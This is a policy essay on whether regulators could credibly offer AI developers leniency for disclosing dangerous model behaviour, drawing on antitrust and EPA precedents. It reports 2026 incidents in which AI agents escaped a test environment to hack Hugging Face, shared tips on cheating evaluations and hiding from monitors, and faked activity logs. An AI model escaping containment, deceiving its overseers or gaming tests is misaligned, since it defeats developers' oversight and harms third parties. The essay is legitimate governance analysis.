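# Which authorities could credibly grant leniency to AI developers for disclosing dangerous model behaviour

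## Leniency for disclosure and the four conditions of a credible promise

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release and monitor them afterwards. Sometimes they find a model behaving in a way that could cause serious harm, such as escaping a test environment or deceiving the people who oversee it. The developer usually learns of this before anyone outside does, and must then decide whether to tell a public authority. An authority that knows can warn others, ask whether rival models do the same, and press for repairs. It can also use the information to punish the developer, as can others once the facts are public.

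Regulators in other fields have addressed this problem with leniency, which means reducing or waiving a penalty because the offender disclosed the violation or cooperated. A violation here means a breach of a legal duty for which an authority can seek a penalty. An offer of leniency does little unless the developer has good reason to expect that the authority will keep its word after the disclosure. Whether an authority could give AI developers that assurance depends on the law that governs it.

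The experience of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows what a developer might have in mind when it decides whether to disclose. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, as the California Attorney General's Office reported in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November the attorney general sued, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the office's summary in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

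In the other episode, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) states that OpenAI confirmed this only after the press had reported it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet; the company denied that its lawyers had done so. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

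Nobody had promised OpenAI leniency in either case, so nobody broke a promise. The lawsuit also can't be attributed to disclosure alone, because the Hugging Face breach had an outside victim and would probably have come out anyway. Still, a lawyer advising the next developer could point out that an investigation, a subpoena and a lawsuit followed the disclosed incident within about four months.

### Leniency and its neighbours

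The vocabulary comes mostly from competition law, where authorities offer lighter fines to companies that confess to a cartel, a secret agreement among rivals to fix prices or divide markets. The International Competition Network's training material for competition authorities, *ICN Curriculum Project* (2019), distinguishes immunity (total exoneration) from leniency (a reduced penalty), but counts both as parts of a "leniency programme". The European Commission likewise describes its cartel programme as offering either total immunity or reduced fines. The broad sense of leniency, which covers both, is the useful one for AI because the size of the reduction matters a great deal.

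Leniency reduces the penalty for an offence, whereas confidentiality limits who may see or use the information disclosed. An authority might keep a developer's report secret and still fine the company over it, or waive the fine and publish everything. American states have legislated on the two separately. Some of their laws on environmental self-audits give firms "privilege" for the information in an audit, and some give "immunity" from penalties for violations that the firm reports. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution because they encouraged firms to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because it gave firms less reason to prevent violations. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to AI developers, but the mechanism isn't specific to pollution, which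 gives some reason to doubt that the most generous promise is always the best one.

Strictly speaking, a safe harbour is a rule that makes conduct lawful if a company meets certain terms. A company that meets them has committed no violation, so there is no penalty to reduce. A company that receives leniency has usually had to admit something, and others may be able to use the admission against it. Writing on AI policy often blurs this distinction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, uses "safe harbor" to describe a form of leniency, in which firms receive reduced penalties or immunity if they discover violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better when combined with "safe harbors or other incentives to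 report", and leniency would be one such incentive.

Finally, an authority may quietly decide not to act. Most enforcers have more potential cases than their staff can handle, and they let many go. The developer benefits, but it has no promise to rely on when deciding whether to disclose. The same official may reopen the file after a newspaper story, or a successor may take a harder line.

### When disclosure pays

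The standard economic treatment is *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by the legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell. They added self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches only some offenders, and found two advantages. The authority saves resources because it need not detect people who come forward, and those people bear less risk because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

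A stripped-down version of the offender's choice needs four quantities. Let F be the fine if the authority discovers the violation without the developer's help, and r the share of that fine which the authority waives in return for disclosure. Let p be the probability that the violation comes out if the developer stays silent. L stands for everything else the developer would owe once the facts were known, such as damages to victims or fines from other authorities. Then disclosure pays when

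(1 − r)F + L < p(F + L).

The left side is the cost of disclosing, which the developer bears for certain. The right side is the expected cost of silence, which is the sum of the full fine and the other liabilities, multiplied by the chance of discovery.

In the simplest case, where L = 0, the fine cancels from both sides, leaving 1 − r < p, or r > 1 − p. If F is €120 million and p is 10%, silence has an expected cost of €12 million. Disclosure is cheaper only if the reduced fine is below €12 million, so the authority must waive more than €108 million, a cut of over 90%. A 50% cut would be enough only if the developer thought discovery more likely than not.

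Because F cancels, a higher fine does not by itself make disclosure more attractive in this case. At €240 million, the required cut is still 90%. If the probability of detection, p, rises to 30%, the required cut falls to just over 70%. An authority that wants developers to disclose therefore has reason to invest in its own detection. Where other liabilities exist, the required cut is larger and can exceed what a single authority can offer.

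A 90% cut largely preserves the fine's deterrent effect here. Before the offer, a developer in this position expected to pay €12 million on average for the violation. With a cut slightly above 90%, it pays slightly less than €12 million for certain, so it has almost as much reason to avoid the violation in the first place. A complete waiver would remove the fine as a deterrent, which fits the pollution evidence on sweeping immunity.

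The inequality leaves out a good deal, including reputation and conscience. Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage disclosure, because customers and investors may punish a company for admitting a dangerous failure, and punish it more if they learn that it hid one. Some managers and engineers will also want to disclose out of conscience, whatever the consequences. Companies sometimes publish such findings without being offered leniency. In September 2026, after the wiki story broke, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour.

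The law may also penalise concealment separately, which raises the expected penalty for staying silent. If hiding the violation doubled the eventual fine, the required cut in the example would fall from 90% to 80%. A company that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat smaller cut than the formula implies because, as Kaplow and Shavell pointed out, disclosure replaces an uncertain sanction with a certain one.

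More seriously, the inequality leaves out the developer's decision whether to investigate. It assumes the developer already knows what its model has done, but much dangerous behaviour comes to light only if somebody looks for it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied the decision to investigate in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, starting from the premise that a firm's own investigation makes it easier for the authority to catch the firm, because investigating leaves behind records and informed staff.

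Suppose a violation does €100 million of harm, and an authority has a 50% chance of catching a firm that has investigated and a 20% chance of catching one that has not. To make the investigating firm face the full harm, the authority must set the fine at €200 million. A firm that has not investigated then expects to pay only €40 million. Finding and fixing the problem would save it €40 million but save society €100 million, so it investigates too little. The firm also knows that investigating may reveal problems too expensive to fix, for which it would then be more likely to be fined. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest, as a benchmark, charging higher fines to firms that did not investigate, though they concede that a regulator may be unable to observe how hard a firm looked.

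A promise of leniency therefore affects how much testing an AI developer does as well as what it reports. A developer that expects punishment for whatever it finds has some reason to run fewer tests for escape or deception. But once it has run the tests and kept the logs, its p is probably higher, which makes disclosure more attractive. In the wiki case, employees talked to reporters, so discovery didn't require an inspector.

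### The temptation to renege

So far the calculation has taken r as given, which assumes that the developer receives the cut the authority announces. But the authority's interests change once the developer discloses. Before disclosure, it will offer a good deal to get the information. Once it has the information, it gains nothing more from keeping the promise in that particular case, while punishing the developer would bring in money, satisfy an angry public and perhaps deter other offenders. Developers can foresee this, and they stay silent if they expect the authority to break its promise. The authority then ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

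An authority can fail to honour an offer of leniency without acting in bad faith. The official who made the offer may leave, the incident may turn out to be worse than it first seemed, or the authority may read a condition such as "full cooperation" more strictly than the developer did.

During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. The state's Department of Public Health and Environment then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the department would never have known of the violations without the company's investigation. They do not describe any promise that the department broke, so the case is evidence that an authority may be tempted to punish what a company discloses, and may do so when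 nothing restrains it.

Even slight doubt that the authority will keep its promise can make an offer of leniency fail. Let q be the developer's estimate of the probability that the authority will keep its promise, and suppose the authority charges the full fine if it doesn't. The expected cut is then qr, and with L = 0 disclosure pays only if qr > 1 − p. In the €120 million example, even a complete waiver fails if the developer thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the authority will break its promise.

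An authority that wants further disclosures has an incentive to keep its promises, because breaking one will deter everyone else from disclosing. It is hard to say whether this is enough for AI. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they would all hear of a betrayal at once, which strengthens the incentive. But serious incidents may be rare, and after a frightening one an official may care far more about the present case than about reports that might arrive three years later.

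### The four conditions

A credible promise of leniency needs four things, and each corresponds to something in the calculation above.

First, the authority must be able to punish. If F is zero, there is nothing to reduce. This depends on the behaviour as well as the authority, because a model can do something dangerous without its developer having broken any law. The wiki incident raises this problem. The Next Web, in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026), judged that it was neither a security breach nor a case of serious harm, two categories for which the EU's voluntary code for AI developers sets reporting deadlines.

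Second, the law must let the authority reduce the penalty by enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Officials cannot waive a penalty that a statute requires them to collect. If the law let an authority take cooperation into account but in practice limited the cut to half, a developer that put its risk of discovery at 10% would still keep quiet.

The third condition is that the authority can commit itself before the developer discloses anything, in a form it can't drop at will. The developer can't easily negotiate terms first, because describing the problem discloses it. An anonymous approach through a lawyer might help, but there are so few frontier developers that the authority could often guess the client. A published policy may not bind the authority firmly enough. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would lower fines for violations that firms found through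 self-audits, disclosed and promptly dealt with, but Pfaff and Sanchirico note that the policy is only a guideline for prosecutorial discretion and settlement talks.

Fourth, the promise must cover enough of the developer's total exposure. An authority can waive its own fine, but generally not victims' claims or another government's penalties. The same problem arises in cartel enforcement, where the OECD's work on leniency examines issues including private enforcement, criminal sanctions and uncoordinated programmes in different jurisdictions. A promise that leaves the developer open to a small lawsuit may still persuade it to disclose, but one that leaves most of its exposure in place will not, however firmly the authority has bound itself.

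The three most natural candidates are the European Commission, California's attorney general and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products) through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) puts these penalties at no more than $1 million per violation. CAISI, a testing and standards body in the Commerce Department renamed CAISSI in 2026, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers.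 The list of its tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes no power to fine.

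## How earlier leniency programmes made their promises credible

The US Justice Department has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978, but hardly anyone accepted for the first fifteen years. Applications rose after the department's Antitrust Division rewrote the offer in 1993. Because the same authority enforced the same law throughout, this is one of the better tests of what makes a promise believable, although fines also rose over the period. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a more cautious offer to polluters in 1995. Its programme is closer to the AI case in one way, because a polluter is often the only one who knows about its violation.

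### The antitrust offer before and after 1993

Under the 1978 policy, a company could hope to escape prosecution if it was the first to disclose its part in a cartel and the government had not yet begun to investigate. When the Division's head, John Shenefield, announced this to a meeting of in-house lawyers, they laughed nervously as they realised he was serious, according to Competition Policy International's *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (2019). Even a company that met every requirement had no assurance of leniency, because the decision remained "at the discretion of the Division", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993), the press release for the new version. The company therefore had to confess to a crime before it knew whether prosecutors would use the confession against it.

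Very few took the risk. *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (Hammond, 2010), a review by the official who then ran the Division's criminal enforcement, reports that the Division received about one application a year, and that none led it to an international cartel or a large domestic one.

The 1993 policy removed the Division's discretion where a company reports before an investigation has begun and meets six conditions. Such a company receives leniency "automatically", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Key Aspects of Revised U.S. Antitrust Division Corporate Leniency Program*. The Division must not already have heard about the cartel from anyone else, so only the first company to report can qualify. The company must have acted promptly to end its part in the cartel after discovering it. It must report candidly and completely, and keep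 cooperating. The confession must come from the company as a whole, not just a few executives. The company must compensate victims where possible, and it must not have coerced others into joining or clearly been the cartel's leader.

The revision also let companies obtain leniency after an investigation had begun, though on less certain terms. When a company qualified automatically, so did every director, officer and employee who confessed with it and cooperated. This mattered a good deal to the executives deciding whether the company should confess, because they can go to prison for price-fixing in the US.

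Both versions offered a complete escape from criminal penalties, but not from victims' claims. The biggest change was in q, the company's estimate of its chance of receiving what the authority had offered. Even slight doubt can deter a company from seeking a complete waiver, so officials who decide case by case can rarely make q high enough.

Hammond (2000), in *Fighting Cartels*, described the change as "the abdication of prosecutorial discretion" and admitted that it hurt. The Division had to accept a number of applicants it would much rather have prosecuted. Those cases may have done more for the programme's credibility than any of its publicity, because they showed lawyers that the Division would keep its promises even when it didn't want to.

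Even the automatic version left some room for dispute. A company first receives conditional leniency, which the Division makes final only after the company has helped to prosecute the other cartel members. Until then, the Division can decide that the company was not "prompt" or "complete". The Division granted conditional leniency to Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, in 2003, but withdrew it on the ground that the company had not left the cartel promptly, and later obtained an indictment. A federal court dismissed the indictment in 2007 because it found that the company had kept its side of the agreement.

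New England Biz Law Update (2009) reported that lawyers suspected this defeat had prompted the Division to clarify the programme's wording. Under the clarified text, a company has generally "discovered" a cartel when its board or its lawyers first learn of it. The episode can't have reassured companies that were thinking of confessing, but it established that a court could hold the Division to a written agreement, a protection that reputation alone can't provide.

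### How much the new promise achieved

The Division has described the results enthusiastically. Hammond (2002), in *Status Report*, put the new rate at more than one application a month, and by 2010 Hammond described a nearly twenty-fold increase. The yearly figures in GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, are less dramatic. The Division received 10 applications in fiscal year 1994, then 5, 3 and 4, and then 15 in 1998. The number peaked at 25 a year from 2003 to 2005. The average for 1994 to 2010 was about 12 a year, including applications from individuals. That is still a large rise from one a year, but it took several years.

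Hammond attributed the slow start to the novelty of the policy, which lawyers and companies needed time to trust. Another explanation is that penalties were still low. Before 1993 no company had paid as much as $3 million for an antitrust crime. In 1996 Archer Daniels Midland, a food-processing company, paid $100 million, and in 1999 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million for leading a vitamin cartel. The rise in applications followed both a firmer promise of leniency and the threat of much larger fines, and it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed. Hammond regarded both as essential, along with a real fear of detection.

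A higher fine made no difference in the simplest case of the earlier calculation, but only because the offender there had no other liabilities. Cartel members do have them, since victims can sue for three times their losses. With a complete waiver (r = 1), the condition for disclosure becomes L < p(F + L), which rearranges to

pF > (1 − p)L.

The left side is the expected fine that the company avoids by disclosing. The right side is its other liabilities, multiplied by the probability that they would never have arisen if it had stayed silent. Suppose p is 10% and L is €20 million, so the right side is €18 million. Waiving a fine of €120 million is worth only €12 million to the company, so it stays silent, but waiving a fine of €240 million is worth €24 million, so it discloses. An authority whose maximum fine is small compared with the damages from likely lawsuits may therefore be unable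 to persuade any company to disclose, even if it waives the whole fine and has firmly bound itself to do so.

In 2004, Congress tried to reduce L directly. Under the new law, a company with leniency that also cooperates with the victims' lawsuits owes only the actual damages it caused. Otherwise it could owe triple damages for the entire cartel. GAO counted 78 applications in the six years before the law and 81 in the six years after, but successful applications about cartels previously unknown to the Division rose from 17 to 33. Officials weren't sure that the law caused this rise, and the law had also raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million. Defence lawyers whose clients had successfully applied told GAO that relief from civil damages had helped slightly, but that avoiding prison and fines had mattered more.

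Not every application in these figures revealed a secret. Of the 54 successful applications in the six years before the law, 23 concerned cartels that the Division already knew about. Another 14 fell under "Amnesty Plus", in which a company negotiating over one cartel reports a second. Fewer than a third involved a company telling the authority something entirely new, which is the situation closest to that of an AI developer.

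Applications also do not show whether the programme reduced the number of cartels, because undiscovered cartels cannot be counted. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) therefore built a theoretical model of how cartels form, collapse and come to light, and used it to predict how the number of discovered cartels should change after a new policy. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump soon after its introduction. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer left to find. Miller tested these predictions against every indictment and information (a formal charge brought without a grand jury) that the Division had issued over twenty years. Discoveries rose after the 1993 revision and then fell, which is consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence.

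Miller's result is the most careful evidence on the American programme described here, but it depends on the model. A later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had become better at hiding, or that the Division was spending its time on fewer, larger cases. There was no comparison group unaffected by the 1993 revision. Because the revision changed several terms at once, the result is stronger evidence for the revision as a whole than for automatic leniency in particular.

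More recent experience suggests that a trusted promise isn't enough by itself. Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates*, noted that the policy went unchanged from 1993 until April 2022. By then, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, both fines and the number of companies coming forward had been falling for several years. There may have been fewer cartels to report, but the decline would also be expected if companies had become less afraid of the consequences of keeping quiet.

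### The EPA's offer to polluters

The EPA's Audit Policy relies more on rewarding firms for checking their own conduct than on fear of being reported by an accomplice. The revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (EPA, 2000), has nine conditions. The firm must have found the violation voluntarily, through an environmental audit or another systematic check, rather than through monitoring that the law already required. It must disclose the violation promptly, normally within 21 days, and independently of any discovery by the government or a private plaintiff. It must also correct the violation, act to prevent a recurrence, and cooperate. Repeat violations do not qualify, nor do certain others, including any that caused serious actual harm.

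The EPA's policy divides a civil penalty into two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that recovers the economic benefit the firm gained by not complying. If a firm meets all nine conditions, the EPA waives the entire gravity part. If it meets all but the requirement of systematic discovery, the EPA waives 75% of that part. The EPA can still collect the economic benefit in either case. It will generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that qualifies.

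A firm that saved $2 million by delaying the purchase of a filter could face a $12 million penalty: $2 million to recover the saving and $10 million for the gravity of the violation. If it discloses the violation and meets every condition for leniency, it pays at most $2 million, or 83% less. If it found the problem by chance but meets the other conditions, it pays up to $4.5 million, or 62.5% less. Assuming the firm has no other liabilities, disclosure lowers its expected penalty in the first case if the risk of discovery is above 17%, and in the second only if that risk is above 37.5%.

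The gap between those two figures rewards firms for looking for violations, which addresses Pfaff and Sanchirico's worry about firms that investigate too little. They suggested higher fines for firms that had not investigated. The EPA instead gives a larger discount to firms that have, and the firm must prove that it did. The EPA also still charges firms for the economic benefit of a violation, so they cannot keep that profit by confessing. However, its promise is weaker than the antitrust one because it is only guidance.

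*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or had singled them out for closer attention. That fits the role of p in the calculation, since a firm that has just been inspected has reason to raise its estimate of the risk of discovery. Inspectors may also choose facilities that have more violations to report, so fear of discovery may not explain the whole relationship. Still, the finding does not support the idea that leniency can substitute for inspection.

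A second study by the same two researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), examined whether voluntary reporting indicates that a firm is policing itself properly. It found that facilities that reported later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention away from them. This is encouraging for an authority worried about rewarding empty confessions, but it doesn't show that reporting caused the improvement. Managers who had already decided to take compliance seriously might have both reported and improved.

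### What carries over to AI developers

The biggest difference is that a cartel has several members. A second company that reaches the Division a few hours after the first can face full prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will get there first. Hammond liked to describe a cartel meeting with one empty chair, where the others wonder whether their missing colleague has gone to the authorities or missed a plane.

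This race raises p without any work by investigators. If a company puts its risk of discovery by the authority at 10%, and each of its four fellow cartel members has an independent 20% chance of confessing, the probability that the cartel comes to light is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8⁴), or about 63%. With L = 0, the cut needed to make confession worthwhile then falls from 90% to 37%. A developer that has found deception in its own model has no fellow members who might confess, so its p stays at 10% unless somebody else can find out.

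Employees are the nearest substitute, as the wiki episode suggests, though outside testers or customers may sometimes notice the same behaviour. White & Case's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025) explains that individuals can obtain protection from prosecution under the antitrust programme by reporting on their own, which puts a company in competition with its own staff. An engineer who reports a model's behaviour has usually committed no offence and so doesn't need leniency, but an AI authority could create some of this pressure by protecting or rewarding employees who report.

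It also would not make sense to copy the rule that only the first to report can benefit. A second confession about the same cartel mostly confirms the first, but if two developers independently find that their models try to escape test environments, the second report is valuable because it suggests that the problem is not limited to one company. An authority that wanted both reports would have to offer leniency to both developers.

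The decision to give up discretion transfers much better. Any authority with the legal power to do so could publish its conditions and commit to granting leniency to every developer that meets them. The Stolt-Nielsen case suggests choosing conditions that a developer can check for itself before it discloses. "Promptly" is a poor condition unless the authority also says when the time starts to run, because an engineer may see something odd in a log weeks before anyone works out what the model was doing, and longer still before the board hears of it. The Division's "marker" system, which lets a company's lawyer reserve a place in the queue while the company investigates, would help. An AI version could protect a developer starting on the date it first calls the authority.

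The clarity of the underlying rules is harder to transfer to AI. The antitrust policy covers price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, which companies generally know to be crimes. A polluter can compare its emissions with the figure in its permit. AI developers' duties are often commitments they wrote themselves, such as a promise to test for certain dangers and respond appropriately. If a model deceives a tester, it may be unclear whether the developer has violated any duty. Developers might also respond to enforcement by writing vaguer commitments, which a factory with a numerical limit cannot do.

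Unclear rules don't always discourage disclosure. After the 2004 law, companies hurried to report even borderline conduct to the Antitrust Division, and 17 of the applications from fiscal year 2005 failed because there was no criminal violation. Those applications were mostly wasted effort for a cartel prosecutor, but an AI authority might find similar reports useful, since dangerous model behaviour is worth knowing about whether or not it broke a law. The authority could promise leniency for any violation a report revealed, without requiring the developer to admit to one first.

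Two of the EPA's exclusions would cause problems if an AI authority adopted them unchanged. Excluding violations that caused serious harm would rule out leniency when the authority most needs information quickly, though leniency would still be available for escapes and deceptions that the developer caught in testing. Limiting leniency to voluntary discoveries would mean that every new legal duty to test or monitor a model reduces the set of findings that qualify.

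The EPA's practice of recovering the economic benefit of a violation is attractive in principle, because a developer shouldn't be able to skip a safety test, profit from an early release and then confess without losing that profit. But the amount would be harder to work out than the price of a filter, since the gain from releasing a model a month before a competitor is largely guesswork and could be far larger than the fine. A developer that couldn't estimate it would have little idea what disclosure would cost.

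Finally, the Antitrust Division had many chances to earn trust. It handled 75 applications between fiscal years 1994 and 2002, before applications peaked, and the same specialist lawyers could see how it treated successive clients. An AI authority may see only a handful of comparable disclosures in its first decade, and the first developer to come forward will have no earlier cases to go by. The authority would therefore have to rely much more on an undertaking that a court would enforce.

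## When dangerous model behaviour is a reportable or punishable matter

An authority can offer leniency only if the developer might otherwise face a penalty, which depends on how the law treats the behaviour the developer has found. Some dangerous behaviour breaks no rule, so there is no penalty to reduce. Developers must report some kinds of behaviour, and failing to do so is a violation. Behaviour can also be evidence of a different violation, such as a careless risk assessment or a breach of the developer's safety framework, its published plan for managing the gravest risks.

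One incident can fall under several of these headings. An escape from a test environment might not trigger any reporting duty but still show that the developer had ignored its own framework. The developer often won't know which headings apply when it decides whether to disclose. Officials and lawyers were still disagreeing about the summer 2026 incidents several months afterwards.

### What the developers disclosed

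The Hugging Face incident began with an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack another company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

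Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the source some days later, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the company said it had learned of the matter only from Hugging Face's disclosure. The breach was already public by then, so OpenAI revealed less by saying its models were responsible than a developer does when it reports something no outsider has noticed.

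On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quoted a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before they went public.

Independent researchers revealed another OpenAI incident in September, when they reported that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. The registry had suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they had done so only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

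### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law encourages but does not require reports about models below that threshold.

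The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident, each with wording that narrows it considerably.

| Kind of incident | Narrowing words | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changing or removal of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) | "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury |
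| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception of the developer by a model, to subvert controls or monitoring | "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"; must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

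Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. On the public facts, he is plainly right about the three kinds that depend on injury or catastrophic harm. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. That describes the incident fairly well, but the definition covers such events only where they could cause death or damage on the scale in the table.

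Deception is a harder question because it requires no injury. KQED omits this category and describes SB 53 as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. Mission Local reports that METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the incident, found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. METR's findings appeared in late August, after Snow had spoken.

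The outcome would then depend on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that can break into a company unsupervised and falsify the record arguably do show it. The counterargument is that these agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which is far short of causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the deception. The office's view also isn't final, because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and a court would then have to interpret the statute.

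Anthropic's three intrusions are easier to classify. Nobody has reported an injury, and the intrusions meet none of SB 53's four definitions unless the models also deceived Anthropic itself. Mission Local also concluded that the law did not cover them.

The 15-day limit runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, which can be uncertain. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but connected its models to Hugging Face only in July. A developer in that position could argue for the later date, much as the Stolt-Nielsen case depended on the meaning of "promptly".

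### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal, obliges them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

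Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several outcomes. As DLA Piper (2025) sets them out, these are

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the management or running of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
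- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's list of reportable incidents is broader than California's in most respects. Serious property damage can qualify without reaching $1 billion, and the clause on fundamental rights could cover a leak of personal data. But the list covers only things that have already gone wrong outside the model. A developer that catches its model falsifying logs before this causes harm might have to report it in California but not in the EU.

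The Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines than the Act's "without undue delay". The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter offers one way to meet the Act's duties on systemic-risk models, as the chapter's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The version of the chapter that the Commission published in July 2025 also allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. A signatory that misses one of these deadlines hasn't necessarily violated the Act, but it loses the simplest way to show that its delay was not undue.

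The Hugging Face breach fits most naturally under the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches. It's less clear whether the breach led to one of the outcomes in Article 3(49). That could depend on whether the agents obtained personal data. KQED reported in July that nobody yet knew whether they had taken customer or partner data.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Accounts of the wiki incident conflict. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, named a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived. Confirmation from a named spokesperson seems the better evidence, though it doesn't establish that the report was on time. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting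 "serious incident" narrowly, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

### The exemption for research and testing

All of this assumes that the Act applied. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before the provider places them on the market or puts them into service. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released.

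Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that treating an escape as putting a model into service would be a stretch. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

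An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Separately, the Commission told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run.

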